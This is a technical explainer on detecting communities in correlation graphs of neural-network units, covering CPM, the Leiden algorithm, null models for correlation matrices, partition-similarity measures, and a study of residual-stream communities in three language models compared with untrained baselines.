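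CPM's results depend heavily on the choice of γ. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov tested CPM on artificial networks with known communities, and set γ to the midpoint between the average edge densities inside and outside communities. CPM then recovered the communities better than Infomap, one of the best earlier methods. Modularity with a similarly calculated resolution did about as well as CPM, and better on the hardest networks. When they set γ to the density of the whole network, CPM did far worse. They attribute the worse results to the choice of resolution, not to the resolution limit. We don't know a language model's communities in advance, so we can't calculate the midpoint for it.

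### What a resolution of 0.001 allows

In a correlation graph, γ is measured in correlation per pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge. Most pairs in a pruned graph have no edge, so a γ of 0.001 is not as small as it seems next to edges of 0.1 or more.

Suppose each member of a community has 20 edges to other members, each with weight 0.1. The total weight inside is n × 20 × 0.1/2 = n, where halving avoids counting each edge twice. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average of 2/(n − 1), which stays above 0.001 until n reaches about 2,000. A single community can therefore contain almost half of a layer with 4,096 units. With edge weights of 0.5, the limit is about 10,000 units, which is more than the layer contains.

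These are upper limits. A large community will still split if it has two parts with too little weight between them. The merge rule shows how much weight is enough:

| Sizes of the two communities | Net weight needed to merge | Edges of 0.1 needed, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | More than 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100 and 100 | More than 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | More than 1,000 | 10 |

Small groups merge easily. With 1,000 independent samples and k = 20, sampling noise alone can produce edges of about 0.09, and one positive edge of that size is enough to merge two groups of nine units that have no other edges between them. But two communities of 1,000 units merge only if about half of each unit's 20 edges go to the other community.

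The effect of γ also depends on k. If each unit in the example had 40 internal edges instead of 20, the largest possible community would be twice as big. Changing k alone therefore changes how finely CPM divides the graph, so we should try several values of γ for each k when testing whether communities depend on k.

### The Leiden algorithm

Finding the partition with the highest score is *NP-hard* for both modularity and CPM, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large graph. For a long time, the most popular approximate method was the Louvain algorithm. It moves nodes one at a time to whichever community raises the score most, then turns each community into a single node and repeats both steps on the smaller graph.

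Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that Louvain can produce communities whose parts have no connection to each other. This can happen when the only node connecting two halves of a community moves to another community. Moving any of the remaining nodes individually may not raise the score, so they stay where they are. Louvain then turns the whole community into a single node, after which the halves can't separate. In six real networks, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised the score. Traag and colleagues warn that people could therefore attribute a shared function to nodes that don't belong together.

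Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split communities:

1. **Local moves.** Put each node in its own community and place all the nodes in a queue in random order. Take the first node and move it to the community that raises the score most, if any move raises it. Then return its neighbours outside that community to the queue, since their best choice may have changed. Continue until the queue is empty.
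2. **Refinement.** Within each community, put every node on its own again and merge nodes into smaller groups. Each merge must raise the score, and both the node and the group it joins must be well connected to the rest of the community. Choose among the possible merges at random, with larger gains more likely.
3. **Aggregation.** Turn each of these smaller groups into a single node and add up the edge weights between them. Groups from the same community start the next round together, but can now move separately. Return to step 1 with the smaller graph, and stop when nothing changes.

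With CPM, the algorithm also records how many original nodes each aggregated node contains, so that it can still calculate the penalty γrs.

The seven-unit graph with k = 5, signed weights and γ = 0.1 illustrates how local moves work. If a3 is first in the queue, joining a1 raises the score by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If a2 is next, joining both of them raises it by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. When g's turn comes, its edges to the three a units total 0.90 and the penalty for joining them is 0.3, so it joins as well.

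One full run through the three steps, including the repeats on smaller graphs, is an *iteration*, and we can start another from the partition it produces. Traag, Waltman and van Eck proved several guarantees:

| When | What Leiden guarantees |
|---|---|
| After every iteration | Every community is connected, and merging any two would not raise the score |
| After an iteration that changes nothing | Moving any single node would not raise the score |
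| After enough iterations | Moving any group of nodes out of its community would not raise the score |

Louvain guarantees only that merging communities would not improve the partition's score and, after repeated iterations, that moving single nodes would not improve it either. The leidenalg package runs Leiden for two iterations by default, which may be too few for Leiden's stronger guarantees. In tests on six networks, one needed more than 750 iterations on average before an iteration changed nothing.

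Even Leiden's strongest guarantee doesn't mean it has found the best partition. Many different partitions can have nearly the same score, and because the algorithm makes random choices, two runs may return different ones.

Algorithms usually save time by evaluating only the communities to which a node already has an edge, but this can miss good communities when a graph has negative edges. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar describe a graph with two groups, in which every node has negative edges to all the nodes in the other group and no edges within its own. Signed modularity is higher when each group forms a community, because its members have less negative weight between them than we would expect by chance. But an algorithm that starts with every node on its own will never evaluate joining two nodes from the same group, since they have no edge between them. leidenalg therefore has an option to evaluate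 every community. CPM with γ above zero doesn't need this option as long as the algorithm lets nodes move to an empty community, because putting a node in a community it has no edges to always gives a lower score than leaving it on its own.

### Partitioning the seven-unit graph

The seven-unit graph is small enough to find the best CPM partition exactly. These are the results for the either-unit rule:

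| k | Weights | γ | Best partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signed or absolute | 0.1 | a units with g; b units |
| 2 | Signed or absolute | 0.25 | a units; b units; g alone |
| 5 | Signed | 0.1 | a units with g; b units |
| 5 | Signed | 0.25 | a units with g; b units |
| 5 | Absolute | 0.1 | All seven together |
| 5 | Absolute | 0.25 | a and b units together; g alone |
| 5 | Absolute | 0.5 | a units; b units; g alone |

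With k = 2, g has edges of 0.32 and 0.30 to the a group, a total of 0.62. The penalty for joining the group's three members is 3γ, which is 0.3 when γ = 0.1 and 0.75 when γ = 0.25, so g joins in the first case and stays alone in the second. In the second case, g stays alone even though γ is below the heaviest edge weight of 0.6, because it can't join a1 without also incurring the penalty for its pairs with a2 and a3. This is a counterexample to a remark by Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov that single-node communities exist only when γ equals the heaviest edge weight in the graph, because otherwise a node would always benefit from joining a neighbour.

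With k = 5, g also has an edge of 0.28 to a3, which raises its total to 0.90, so it now joins the a group even when γ = 0.25. The underlying correlations are the same, so this change comes entirely from pruning.

The signs matter when k = 5 because the graph has negative edges. The nine edges between the a and b groups have a net weight of −3.6, so the groups don't merge for any γ of zero or more. With absolute weights, the total is 3.6, which exceeds the penalty for merging (9γ) when γ is below 0.4. Absolute weights can still separate the groups if γ is between 0.4 and 0.6, because edges within groups are stronger than edges between them. Signed weights separate the groups for any γ below 0.6. Signed modularity gives the same partition as signed CPM with γ = 0.1. This partition scores 0.49, compared with 0.42 if g is alone.

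This advantage depends on the signs being meaningful. If we flip the sign of a1, signed CPM with γ = 0.1 moves it to the b group, while the partition based on absolute weights stays the same.

### Infomap and spectral clustering

Infomap instead uses a random walk. A walker moves from node to node, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight, and the goal is to record the walker's path in as few bits as possible. If the walker tends to stay long within one group of nodes, we can save space by using short codes for the nodes within each group and an extra code whenever the walker changes groups. Infomap chooses the partition that gives the shortest average description. It requires no γ, but it has an implicit bias about the size of communities.

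Standard Infomap can't use negative edges because a step in a random walk can't have a negative probability. We have to either drop those edges or use absolute weights. Fernando and Guitchounts use absolute weights when they compare Infomap with CPM. In the seven-unit graph with k = 5 and absolute weights, a walker at a1 moves to a b unit 44% of the time. Describing the walk takes 2.77 bits per step with all the units in one community, and 3.54 bits with the a units and g in one community and the b units in another, so Infomap chooses one community over this split. If we drop the negative edges instead, the walker can't cross between the two groups.

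Spectral clustering gives each node a position in space and then groups nodes that are close together. The positions come from the *eigenvectors* of the *Laplacian*, a matrix derived from the graph. The method assigns each node i a number x(i) so that nodes with strong edges between them have similar numbers. We usually have to choose the number of communities in advance.

For signed graphs, Traag, Doreian and Mrvar describe a *signed Laplacian*, whose eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues keep this sum small:

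Σ |w(ij)| × [x(i) − s(ij)x(j)]²

The sum covers all the edges, and s(ij) is 1 for a positive edge and −1 for a negative one. A positive edge adds nothing if its two nodes have the same number, and a negative edge adds nothing if they have opposite numbers. In the seven-unit graph with k = 5, giving 1 to the a units and g and −1 to the b units makes the sum zero, which is possible only because the graph is perfectly balanced. Real graphs are rarely balanced, but the signs of x still suggest a way to divide the nodes into two groups.

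This works best when a graph has two opposing groups. If three groups all have negative edges between them, two of the groups must share a value of 1 or −1, so we need at least two eigenvectors to separate all three. CPM can return three communities without modification.

Another option is to fit a statistical model of how the edges arose. *Balanced Stochastic Block Model for Community Detection in Signed Networks* (2026) applies a model based on structural balance to relations between 52 countries from 1941 to 1943, with 237 positive and 184 negative edges. It first tests whether the network tends towards balance and finds strong evidence that it does. The model then puts the core Axis powers in one community and divides the Allies among several, including one around the United Kingdom and the Commonwealth and one around the United States. The balance test would be less informative for a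 correlation graph, because strong correlations produce balanced triangles automatically.

### Why negative edges are not enough

Negative edges show which units belong apart, but we can't find the communities from them alone, because the easiest way to satisfy every negative edge is to put each unit in its own community. CPM does this if we remove the positive edges, because every community of two or more units then scores below zero.

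We could instead look for the smallest number of communities with no negative edges inside them. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar point out that this is the same as graph colouring, the general form of colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Graph colouring is another problem with no known efficient solution. This approach also treats the absence of a negative edge as a reason to put two units together, although they may be unrelated, and most pairs in a pruned graph have no edge of either sign.

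If we treat the negative edges as positive and run an ordinary algorithm, it groups units that we want to separate. In the seven-unit graph with k = 5 and γ = 0.1, for example, CPM would put the a and b units together, because almost all the negative weight is between them.

Traag and Bruggeman measured how much each sign contributes to the communities found in a network of 161 countries. Military alliances from 1993 to 2001 were the positive edges, and disputes from the same period were the negative edges. Using both, they found six power blocs. The communities found from alliances alone had about 64% agreement with these blocs, and those from disputes alone had about 30%. Of all disputes, 24% were between countries in the same bloc, such as Russia and Georgia, so a negative edge doesn't always put two nodes in different communities.

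Many units can't all have strong negative correlations with one another, because the average pairwise correlation among n units can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). If we take one unit from each of ten communities, for example, the correlations among them can't average less than −0.11. In a layer with many communities, negative correlations between communities will therefore tend to be weak, and top-k pruning will remove most of them if each unit has 20 stronger positive correlations.

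## Telling communities from chance

Community detection returns groups even when the data contain none. With 4,096 independent units, 1,000 samples and k = 20, every edge in the pruned graph is noise, yet CPM with γ = 0.001 still merges units joined by positive edges.

A high score is also weak evidence of communities. Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018), in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*, scored the communities in a brain scan of 264 regions using a version of modularity for correlations that can exceed 1. The best partition scored 1.82, but random matrices whose correlations had the same mean and variance scored 1.84 on average. To interpret a score, we need a *null model*, a description of what the data would look like without the structure we are testing for.

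### Why random rewiring does not fit correlations

Modularity's null model redistributes edge weight at random while preserving each unit's strength. This treats the edges as independent, but among any three units, two strong correlations restrict the third. If we fill a matrix with random correlations between −1 and 1, the result is a valid correlation matrix about 62% of the time for three units and 2% for five. Masuda and colleagues note in their review that large matrices filled this way are almost never valid.

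MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2014), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what modularity expects when we apply it to a full correlation matrix. Let S be the sum of all the units' z-scores on each sample. If we include each unit's correlation with itself, the expected weight between units i and j is

k(i)k(j)/2m = r(i, S) × r(j, S)

A pair of units counts as unusually correlated only if its correlation exceeds the product of each unit's correlation with the total. For independent units and unlimited data, the correct expected correlation is zero.

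The resulting bias is worst when communities differ in size. Suppose a layer has a group of 80 identical units and a group of 20 identical units, with no correlation between the groups:

| Pair of units | Actual correlation | Modularity's expectation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the group of 80 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Both in the group of 20 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| One in each group | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

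The larger group barely counts as a community. If we multiply the expectations by 1.1, a common way to look for smaller communities, the group splits into 80 single units even though the units are all identical. Signed modularity also has the wrong null model, because it treats edges as independent. CPM avoids this particular bias because it subtracts the same γ from every pair.

The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion. Masuda, Kojaku and Sano measured clustering in five datasets: a questionnaire on motivation at school, two brain scans, and Japanese and US stock prices. By a standard weighted measure, all five had significantly more clustering than independent noise, but significantly less than random matrices that preserved each unit's total correlation with the others.

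### Noise, a global mode and groups

MacMahon and Garlaschelli's alternative is to split the correlation matrix into parts. Each *eigenvalue* of the matrix is the variance of the z-scored activations along one principal axis, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the axis's direction. The eigenvalues add up to the number of units, N. If the units were independent and we had unlimited samples, every eigenvalue would be 1. With T samples, noise spreads them over a range given by the *Marchenko-Pastur distribution*, which runs from λ− to λ+:

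λ± = (1 ± √(N/T))²

The method then has four steps:

1. Assign every eigenvalue up to λ+ to the noise part.
2. Assign the largest eigenvalue to the *global mode*, a signal that moves all the units in the same direction.
3. Assign the remaining eigenvalues to the group part.
4. Rebuild a matrix from the group part alone, and find the partition with the largest total inside its communities.

They tried this on 445 US stocks over 2,500 trading days. The largest eigenvalue was about 175, well above the noise limit of about 2, and a few others also exceeded the limit. When they shuffled each stock's daily changes, the eigenvalues matched the formula.

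In the best partition, the total correlation left between any two communities is zero or negative, because otherwise merging them would raise the score. Communities found this way therefore tend to look opposed, but only relative to the global mode.

The paper requires more samples than units, which rules out 4,096 units with 1,000 samples. Subtracting each unit's average leaves at most 999 directions in which the activations can vary, so at least 3,097 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The other 999 share a total variance of 4,096, an average of about 4.1 each. The formula still gives the range of these nonzero eigenvalues. A matrix that compares samples instead of units has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, and it swaps the roles of units and samples, so the requirement is met. With N/T = 4.096, noise eigenvalues run from about 1.05 to 9.1.

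We can also work out which groups would be detectable. If n units all correlate at r and are independent of the rest, their shared signal has a true eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)r. A standard result for large random matrices is that this signal stands out from the noise only if its true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(N/T).

| Independent samples | Zero eigenvalues | Range of nonzero noise eigenvalues | Smallest visible group with r = 0.1 |
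|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | At least 3,847 | 9.3 to 25.5 | 42 units |
| 1,000 | At least 3,097 | 1.05 to 9.1 | 22 units |
| 10,000 | None expected | 0.13 to 2.7 | 8 units |

The first row also applies to a dataset of 1,000 texts made up of 250 texts repeated four times. Anyone who used the limit for 1,000 samples on that dataset would mistake noise eigenvalues between 9.1 and 25.5 for structure.

A strong global mode lowers the noise limit because it leaves less variance for everything else. The correction in Masuda and colleagues' review is to multiply λ+ by 1 − λ(max)/N, where λ(max) is the largest eigenvalue. If the global mode accounts for a quarter of the variance, the limit for 1,000 samples falls from 9.1 to 6.9.

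In RMSNorm models, the signs of residual coordinates are arbitrary. Flipping them leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so we can still count how many exceed the noise limit. But it flips entries of the eigenvectors, so the eigenvector for a signal shared by the whole layer would have both positive and negative entries and would not look like a global mode.

### A configuration model for correlation matrices

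In network science, a *configuration model* generates random graphs that preserve the number or total weight of each node's edges. Masuda, Kojaku and Sano built an equivalent for correlations. They use a multivariate normal distribution, chosen as the most random distribution of activations that preserves, on average, each unit's variance and its total correlation with the other units. They fit its parameters step by step, draw as many samples from it as the original data had, and calculate a correlation matrix from those samples. Every matrix they generate is therefore a valid correlation matrix.

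They then looked for communities in the five datasets with three null models, and compared each score with scores from 1,000 random matrices:

| What the null model preserves | Datasets with significant communities |
|---|---|
| Each unit's total correlation | 5 of 5 |
| The noise part | 4 of 5 |
| The noise part and the largest eigenvalue | 0 of 5 |

The significance results don't establish that the communities are real under one null model and absent under another. The second and third null models can't generate random matrices, so the researchers used ones from a simpler model that treats all units alike. With the second null model, the algorithm put all the stocks in each market into a single community, so two of that model's four significant results involve no division. The researchers suggest that the first null model gave significant results throughout because the datasets were long,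 which makes random scores vary little. The Japanese stocks, for example, scored only 0.03, compared with an average of 0.01 for random matrices.

In another test, more relevant to CPM, they used the configuration model to build a matrix without communities for each dataset, then searched these matrices using other null models. In one null model, the expected correlation for every pair is the dataset's average, which is the same as running CPM on the full matrix with γ set to that average. With this model, they found significant communities in all five matrices. In another, the expected correlation is zero, which corresponds to γ = 0, and they found significant communities in two. If we compare a CPM score only with random data in which all units are alike, we may therefore mistake differences in the units' total correlation for communities.

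The configuration model is hard to use on a language model. The largest matrix that Masuda, Kojaku and Sano tried had 500 units, and their fitting method often fails when there are fewer samples than units.

### What carries over after top-k pruning

The Marchenko-Pastur limits do not apply to a pruned correlation matrix, because pruning can produce a correlation matrix that no data could produce. Suppose three units have correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and we set the 0.7 to zero. The pruned matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.27, but the eigenvalues of a real correlation matrix are variances, which can't be negative.

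We can still apply the null model before pruning. In their review, Masuda and colleagues recommend generating null correlation matrices and turning them into graphs in the same way as the real one. For a language model, we would simulate activations for 4,096 units and 1,000 samples, calculate their correlations, prune with the same k and run the same algorithm with the same γ.

A simple null model with one shared signal gives each unit the activation

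z(i) = a(i) × g + √(1 − a(i)²) × e(i)

where g is the shared signal, e(i) is the unit's own noise, and a(i) is the unit's correlation with the signal. Units i and j then correlate at a(i)a(j). In an RMSNorm model, about half of the a values should be negative, so even this null model can produce two opposing communities.

Another option is to remove the noise and the global mode first, then prune the group part. The steps are then in a valid order, but top-k pruning still keeps k edges for each unit, even if the unit belongs to no group.

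### Measuring how similar two partitions are

Several of the controls below require a comparison between two partitions of the same units. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much knowing a unit's community in one partition tells us about its community in the other:

NMI = 2I(X, Y) / [H(X) + H(Y)]

H is the entropy of a partition, which is the average number of bits needed to record a unit's community. I is the number of bits the two partitions share. NMI is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for statistically independent ones.

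The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) counts pairs of units instead. Let A be the number of pairs that are together in the first partition, B the number together in the second, and J the number together in both. If there are M pairs in total, we would expect AB/M pairs to be together in both by chance, so

ARI = (J − AB/M) / [(A + B)/2 − AB/M]

ARI is 1 for identical partitions, averages 0 for random partitions with the same community sizes, and can be negative.

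For example, some settings group g with the a units in the seven-unit graph, and others put it in a community by itself. The first partition places 9 pairs of units in the same community. The second places 6, all of which are also together in the first. Out of 21 pairs, we would expect 2.57 to be together in both partitions by chance. ARI is (6 − 2.57)/(7.5 − 2.57) = 0.70, and NMI is 0.81.

NMI is not corrected for chance, and it tends to be higher when there are many small communities. A partition that puts each of the seven units in its own community contains no information about which units belong together, yet its NMI with the first partition is 0.52, while its ARI is 0.

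This correction matters in practice. Masuda, Kojaku and Sano compared the communities in their two brain scans using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pairs together in both partitions by the number together in at least one. We can convert their results to ARI using the community sizes they report:

| What the null model preserves | Jaccard index | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| The noise part | 0.57 | 0.40 |
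| The noise part and the largest eigenvalue | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Each unit's total correlation | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The order stays the same, but all three values fall. The null model with the least consistent communities also produced the best match to the known functions of the brain regions, so agreement between partitions does not show which partition is most meaningful.

### Practical controls

No single control is enough, because each one rules out a different explanation:

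| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each unit's activations across samples | Noise and pruning alone produced the communities |
| Draw random partitions with the same community sizes | Sizes alone explain a match with layers or known functions |
| Split the data in half | The communities depend on particular samples |
| Use other datasets | They depend on one kind of input |
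| Repeat the algorithm with different seeds | They depend on its random choices |
| Vary k and γ | They depend on the settings |
| Use an untrained network | The architecture and inputs produce them without training |

Shuffling preserves each unit's distribution of activations but destroys all its real correlations with other units, including those due to a global mode or a few extreme samples. Almost any trained network should therefore pass this test. Shuffling also removes the dependence between neighbouring samples, such as consecutive passages from one article. To keep this dependence, we can instead rotate each unit's list of activations by a different random amount, moving entries that pass the end back to the beginning. Masuda and colleagues' review describes this method for time series.

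When splitting the data, we should keep all passages from the same article in the same half, or the two halves will share information. We should also expect imperfect agreement between the halves, since having only 500 samples in each raises the noise cutoff for k = 20 from 0.09 to about 0.13. We can also draw many random samples of articles, repeat the whole analysis on each, and record how often each pair of units is placed in the same community. This identifies stable groups even if the rest of the partition changes.

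The test on other datasets should use the same network. *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) instead compared separately trained small networks that add and remove neurons during training. Clusters of neurons with correlated responses were clearer in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and AG News (news articles) than in those trained on CIFAR-10. However, the CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 49% accuracy, compared with 87% and 89% for the others, so their weaker clusters might reflect how much the networks had learned.

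FlowGenesis also adds neurons by copying the incoming weights of existing ones with small changes, so it creates correlated pairs by design. The CIFAR-10 networks added the most neurons, about 1,200 each, yet had the weakest clusters, so copying probably isn't the main reason for the difference between datasets. It is still a reason to compare these networks with ones that grow without copying.

Comparing communities across training runs is harder because NMI and ARI require the same units in both partitions. In the Fashion-MNIST networks, overall representations had a similarity of about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the neurons' weights had a similarity of only about 0.44, even after Kazanskii matched the neurons as well as possible. Unit-by-unit matching may therefore be too poor to compare communities usefully.

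An untrained network can have communities because its units receive related inputs through the same architecture. To control for this, Fernando and Guitchounts compared trained and untrained versions of OLMo, one of their three language models. The comparison is most informative when the dataset, k and γ are the same for both networks. For residual streams, we should also run the random-rotation and sign-flip tests, which check whether the communities depend on an arbitrary choice of axes or signs.

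### Ten seeds on the attention heads of GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used several of these controls on a graph of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The edges come from weights instead of correlations. If one head writes to the residual stream with matrix W and a later head reads from it with matrix R, their coupling is

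C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the second head reads from the same directions that the first writes to.

Wang first compared the couplings with those of randomly oriented heads. About 47% of possible connections were at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with 2% to 3% in an untrained model. This shows that training affects the couplings, but random orientation is so easy to reject as a null model that this test can't identify the important ones. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type that spanned the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512, choosing the cutoff so that at most about 5% of those kept should be false discoveries.

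The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into five communities, and the partition was stable across ten seeds. In every run, one community of about 30 heads contained all five of the model's *induction heads*, which help it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A random set of 30 heads would include all five about once in 3,400 tries. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because any of the five communities could have contained them. Induction heads may also share a community only because they are in similar layers.

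The ten seeds rule out an accident of the algorithm's random choices, but all ten runs used the same graph, so they would share any errors in its edges. Ablation gives stronger evidence. Wang fixed the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their averages, which removed 94.7% of the model's benefit from repeated text. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. The community therefore included other heads that contribute to copying, which Wang could not have found by looking only for induction heads.

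### Description or inference

Tiago Peixoto argues in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks* (2021) that many researchers use the wrong kind of method for the conclusions they want to draw. Descriptive methods, such as modularity and CPM, find the partition that best meets a chosen criterion. Inferential methods fit a model of how the graph arose, and add communities only if they explain the edges well enough to justify the extra complexity. According to Peixoto, we need an inferential method if learning that the graph was completely random would change our conclusions.

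He also objects to testing a partition by comparing its score with scores from random graphs. Suppose a layer has one real group of 100 units and 3,996 independent units. The partition's score could easily be higher than in shuffled data, but most of its communities would still be noise. Rejecting the null model shows that the data contain some structure, not that every community is real. Rerunning the algorithm with different seeds doesn't solve this, since it can find the same false communities every time.

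Inferential methods have their own difficulties with correlations. Masuda and colleagues' review describes one such method, the *weighted stochastic block model*, which can handle negative weights and estimate the number of communities. It first maps the correlations from between −1 and 1 to an unlimited range, then models the weights with normal distributions. But such models usually treat edges as independent once the communities are known, whereas correlations restrict one another. A model of this kind could therefore add communities to fit patterns that arise only from these restrictions.

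The main reply to Peixoto is that a descriptive partition can be useful without correctly describing how the graph arose. Peixoto accepts this when a useful division is the only aim. Someone who uses communities to choose which units to ablate can tolerate some false ones, because the ablation tests each group separately. Wang's result about copying, for instance, would still hold even if the other four communities were meaningless. But this defence doesn't cover claims about the partition itself, such as how many modules a layer has or whether training makes it more modular. Those claims need a suitable null model or an inferential method, because they would change if the graph were random.

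## Communities in the residual streams of three language models

In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts built signed correlation graphs for three large language models and for an untrained version of one of them. They mainly studied how small disturbances travel from layer to layer, and used communities to examine whether groups of correlated units affect this.

### From Wikipedia passages to communities

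| Model | Version | Blocks | Residual coordinates | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Final | 32 | 4,096 | 64 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Steps 0, 471,000 and 1,413,814 of pretraining | 32 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final, after further training to follow instructions | 42 | 2,560 | 84 |

At step 0, OLMo has random weights and has learned nothing.

Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages from the training part of WikiText-2 through each version and kept only the last token's activations. They recorded the residual stream twice per block, before the attention part and then before the MLP part. For each snapshot they built a signed correlation graph, using top-k pruning with k = 20 and keeping the larger absolute weight for each pair. They then ran the Leiden algorithm with CPM, using γ = 0.001 on the positive subgraph and γ = 0 on the negative one.

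Each layer had between 6 and 87 non-degenerate communities, and the communities changed gradually with depth. That range covers all five versions, including untrained OLMo, so we can infer little about learning from the number of communities. We would also expect gradual change from the architecture, because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

The 1,000 passages probably come from few articles. *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* from Salesforce lists 600 articles in the training set, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.wikitext2* lists 36,718 lines, so the average article has about 61 lines, including headings and blank lines. Fernando and Guitchounts filtered passages by length and took them in dataset order, so their sample would cover about 16 articles of average length if the filter removed nothing and about 50 if it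 removed two-thirds of the lines. For units that respond mainly to an article's topic, the sampling error would be between 0.14 and 0.25, instead of the 0.032 expected from 1,000 independent samples.

### How a block responds to small changes

The *Jacobian* of a block is a matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i after the block, per unit of change in unit j before it, when the change is very small. For example, a block with two units might have the Jacobian

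J = [1, 0.5; 0, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising the second unit by 0.01 raises the first by 0.005 and the second by 0.01. The length of the second column, √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12, measures how strongly the block responds to the second unit overall. The first column has a length of 1.

A block adds its output to the residual stream, so J = I + R. The identity matrix I represents the stream passing through unchanged, and R is the sensitivity of what the block adds.

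Fernando and Guitchounts computed an exact Jacobian for each block on each of the 1,000 samples, and also averaged them. They passed only the last token's activation through an isolated copy of the block, so the token could attend only to itself. Their Jacobians therefore leave out how the block's attention normally combines the last token with information from the rest of the passage, although the correlations come from activations that reflect the whole passage.

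Fernando and Guitchounts then computed a *self-alignment* score for each block. It measures the overlap between the 64 input directions that the block's average Jacobian stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions among 4,096 units. They describe blocks with high scores as near-symmetric and blocks with low scores as non-normal.

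| Version | Early blocks | Middle blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo, final | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

A block can score high without being organised. If R is small, JJᵀ and JᵀJ differ only in the very small terms RRᵀ and RᵀR, so the input and output directions nearly coincide regardless of R's structure. The score may therefore partly measure how little a block changes the stream.

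Multiplying the Jacobians of all the blocks shows how a disturbance entering the first block would affect the output of the last. In the trained models, most disturbances shrink into a few directions. The *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that still matter, was 7.1 in Llama, 5.9 in Gemma and 55.5 in OLMo. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian, the effective rank rose to 45.4, 39.3 and 314. Untrained OLMo did not have this bottleneck, so training evidently produces it.

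None of these results involves communities. To connect the two, Fernando and Guitchounts ran three tests.

### Communities and sensitivities do not change together

If communities shape how disturbances travel, the sensitivities might change most in the layers where the communities reorganise most. Fernando and Guitchounts measured reorganisation between neighbouring layers as 1 minus the NMI of their partitions.

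To measure sensitivities at the level of communities, they reduced J to a smaller matrix:

K = C(out)ᵀ J C(in)

Each column of C represents one community, with 1/√n for each of the community's n members and zero for every other unit. An entry of K therefore sums the effects of one community's units on another's, adjusted for the sizes of the two communities. The researchers computed Spearman correlations between reorganisation and the change in K's largest stretching factor, and between reorganisation and the change in the share of J that K captures.

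| Version | Largest stretching factor | Share of J captured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.09 (p = 0.638) | −0.36 (p = 0.046) |
| OLMo, untrained | −0.19 (p = 0.300) | −0.27 (p = 0.144) |
| OLMo, step 471,000 | 0.01 (p = 0.978) | 0.05 (p = 0.791) |
| OLMo, final | 0.28 (p = 0.125) | 0.08 (p = 0.674) |
| Gemma | 0.39 (p = 0.012) | −0.17 (p = 0.299) |

Two of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but the relationships they describe run in opposite directions. If there were no real relationship, ten independent tests would still produce at least two such p-values about 9% of the time, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for ten tests. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the effect isn't robust across architectures and do not pursue it. Each test used only 31 pairs of layers (41 in Gemma), so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

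### The untrained model also passes the second test

The second test is whether communities summarise the Jacobian better than chance. Sorting the rows and columns of J by community divides it into blocks, and every entry is then replaced with the average of its block. The *variance captured* is the sum of the squared entries after this averaging, divided by the sum before it. It is high if units in the same community have similar effects on the units in each of the other communities.

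Fernando and Guitchounts compared the result with 100 random partitions with communities of the same sizes. In untrained OLMo, the real communities captured more than the random ones in all 32 layers, with a median z-score of 19.2.

Fernando and Guitchounts warn that researchers who interpret communities as learned organisation without checking an untrained model risk attributing to the training data structure that the architecture produces before any training. They recommend that papers on activation graphs report a randomly initialised baseline whenever possible.

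Other interpretability research supports this advice. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and random models. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well for both, and an automatic pipeline explained their components about equally well. But in *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders from a trained model clearly beat those from a random one on most tests that use labelled data, such as finding components that predict a known property of the text. Comparing a trained model with a random baseline therefore shows which measures respond to learning. Variance captured does not, at least as a pass-or-fail test.

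At least two things other than a modular network could explain the untrained result. Both explanations are inferences from the published method, and Fernando and Guitchounts tested neither.

#### The identity matrix may produce the result

In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues of the Jacobians cluster tightly around 1 in every block after the first, and self-alignment is high in the middle and late blocks. These Jacobians are therefore close to the identity matrix, so each unit mainly affects itself.

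Suppose J is exactly the identity. If n(ab) is the number of units that are in community a before the block and community b after it, the variance captured among d units is

(1/d) Σ n(ab)² / [n(a) n(b)]

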